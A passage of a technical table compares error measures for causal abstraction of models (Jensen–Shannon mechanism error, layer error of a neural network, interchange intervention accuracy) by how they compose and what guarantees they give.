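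| Jensen–Shannon error of each mechanism, from every detailed setting | Adds over mechanisms | Adds over mechanisms | Adds once per use, if the rest of the system reads only abstract values | Every event, under interventions on whole groups | Groups follow the causal order of the simple model |
| Layer error of a neural network | Adds | Adds, after multiplying by stretch factors | Multiplied by the stretch factor of the rest of the system | Outputs for every input covered | Each layer's error holds for the values that reach it |
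| Interchange intervention accuracy | Failure rates add only if the swaps are the same | No general bound | No general bound | Average agreement between outputs | Same distribution of inputs and swaps as in the test |
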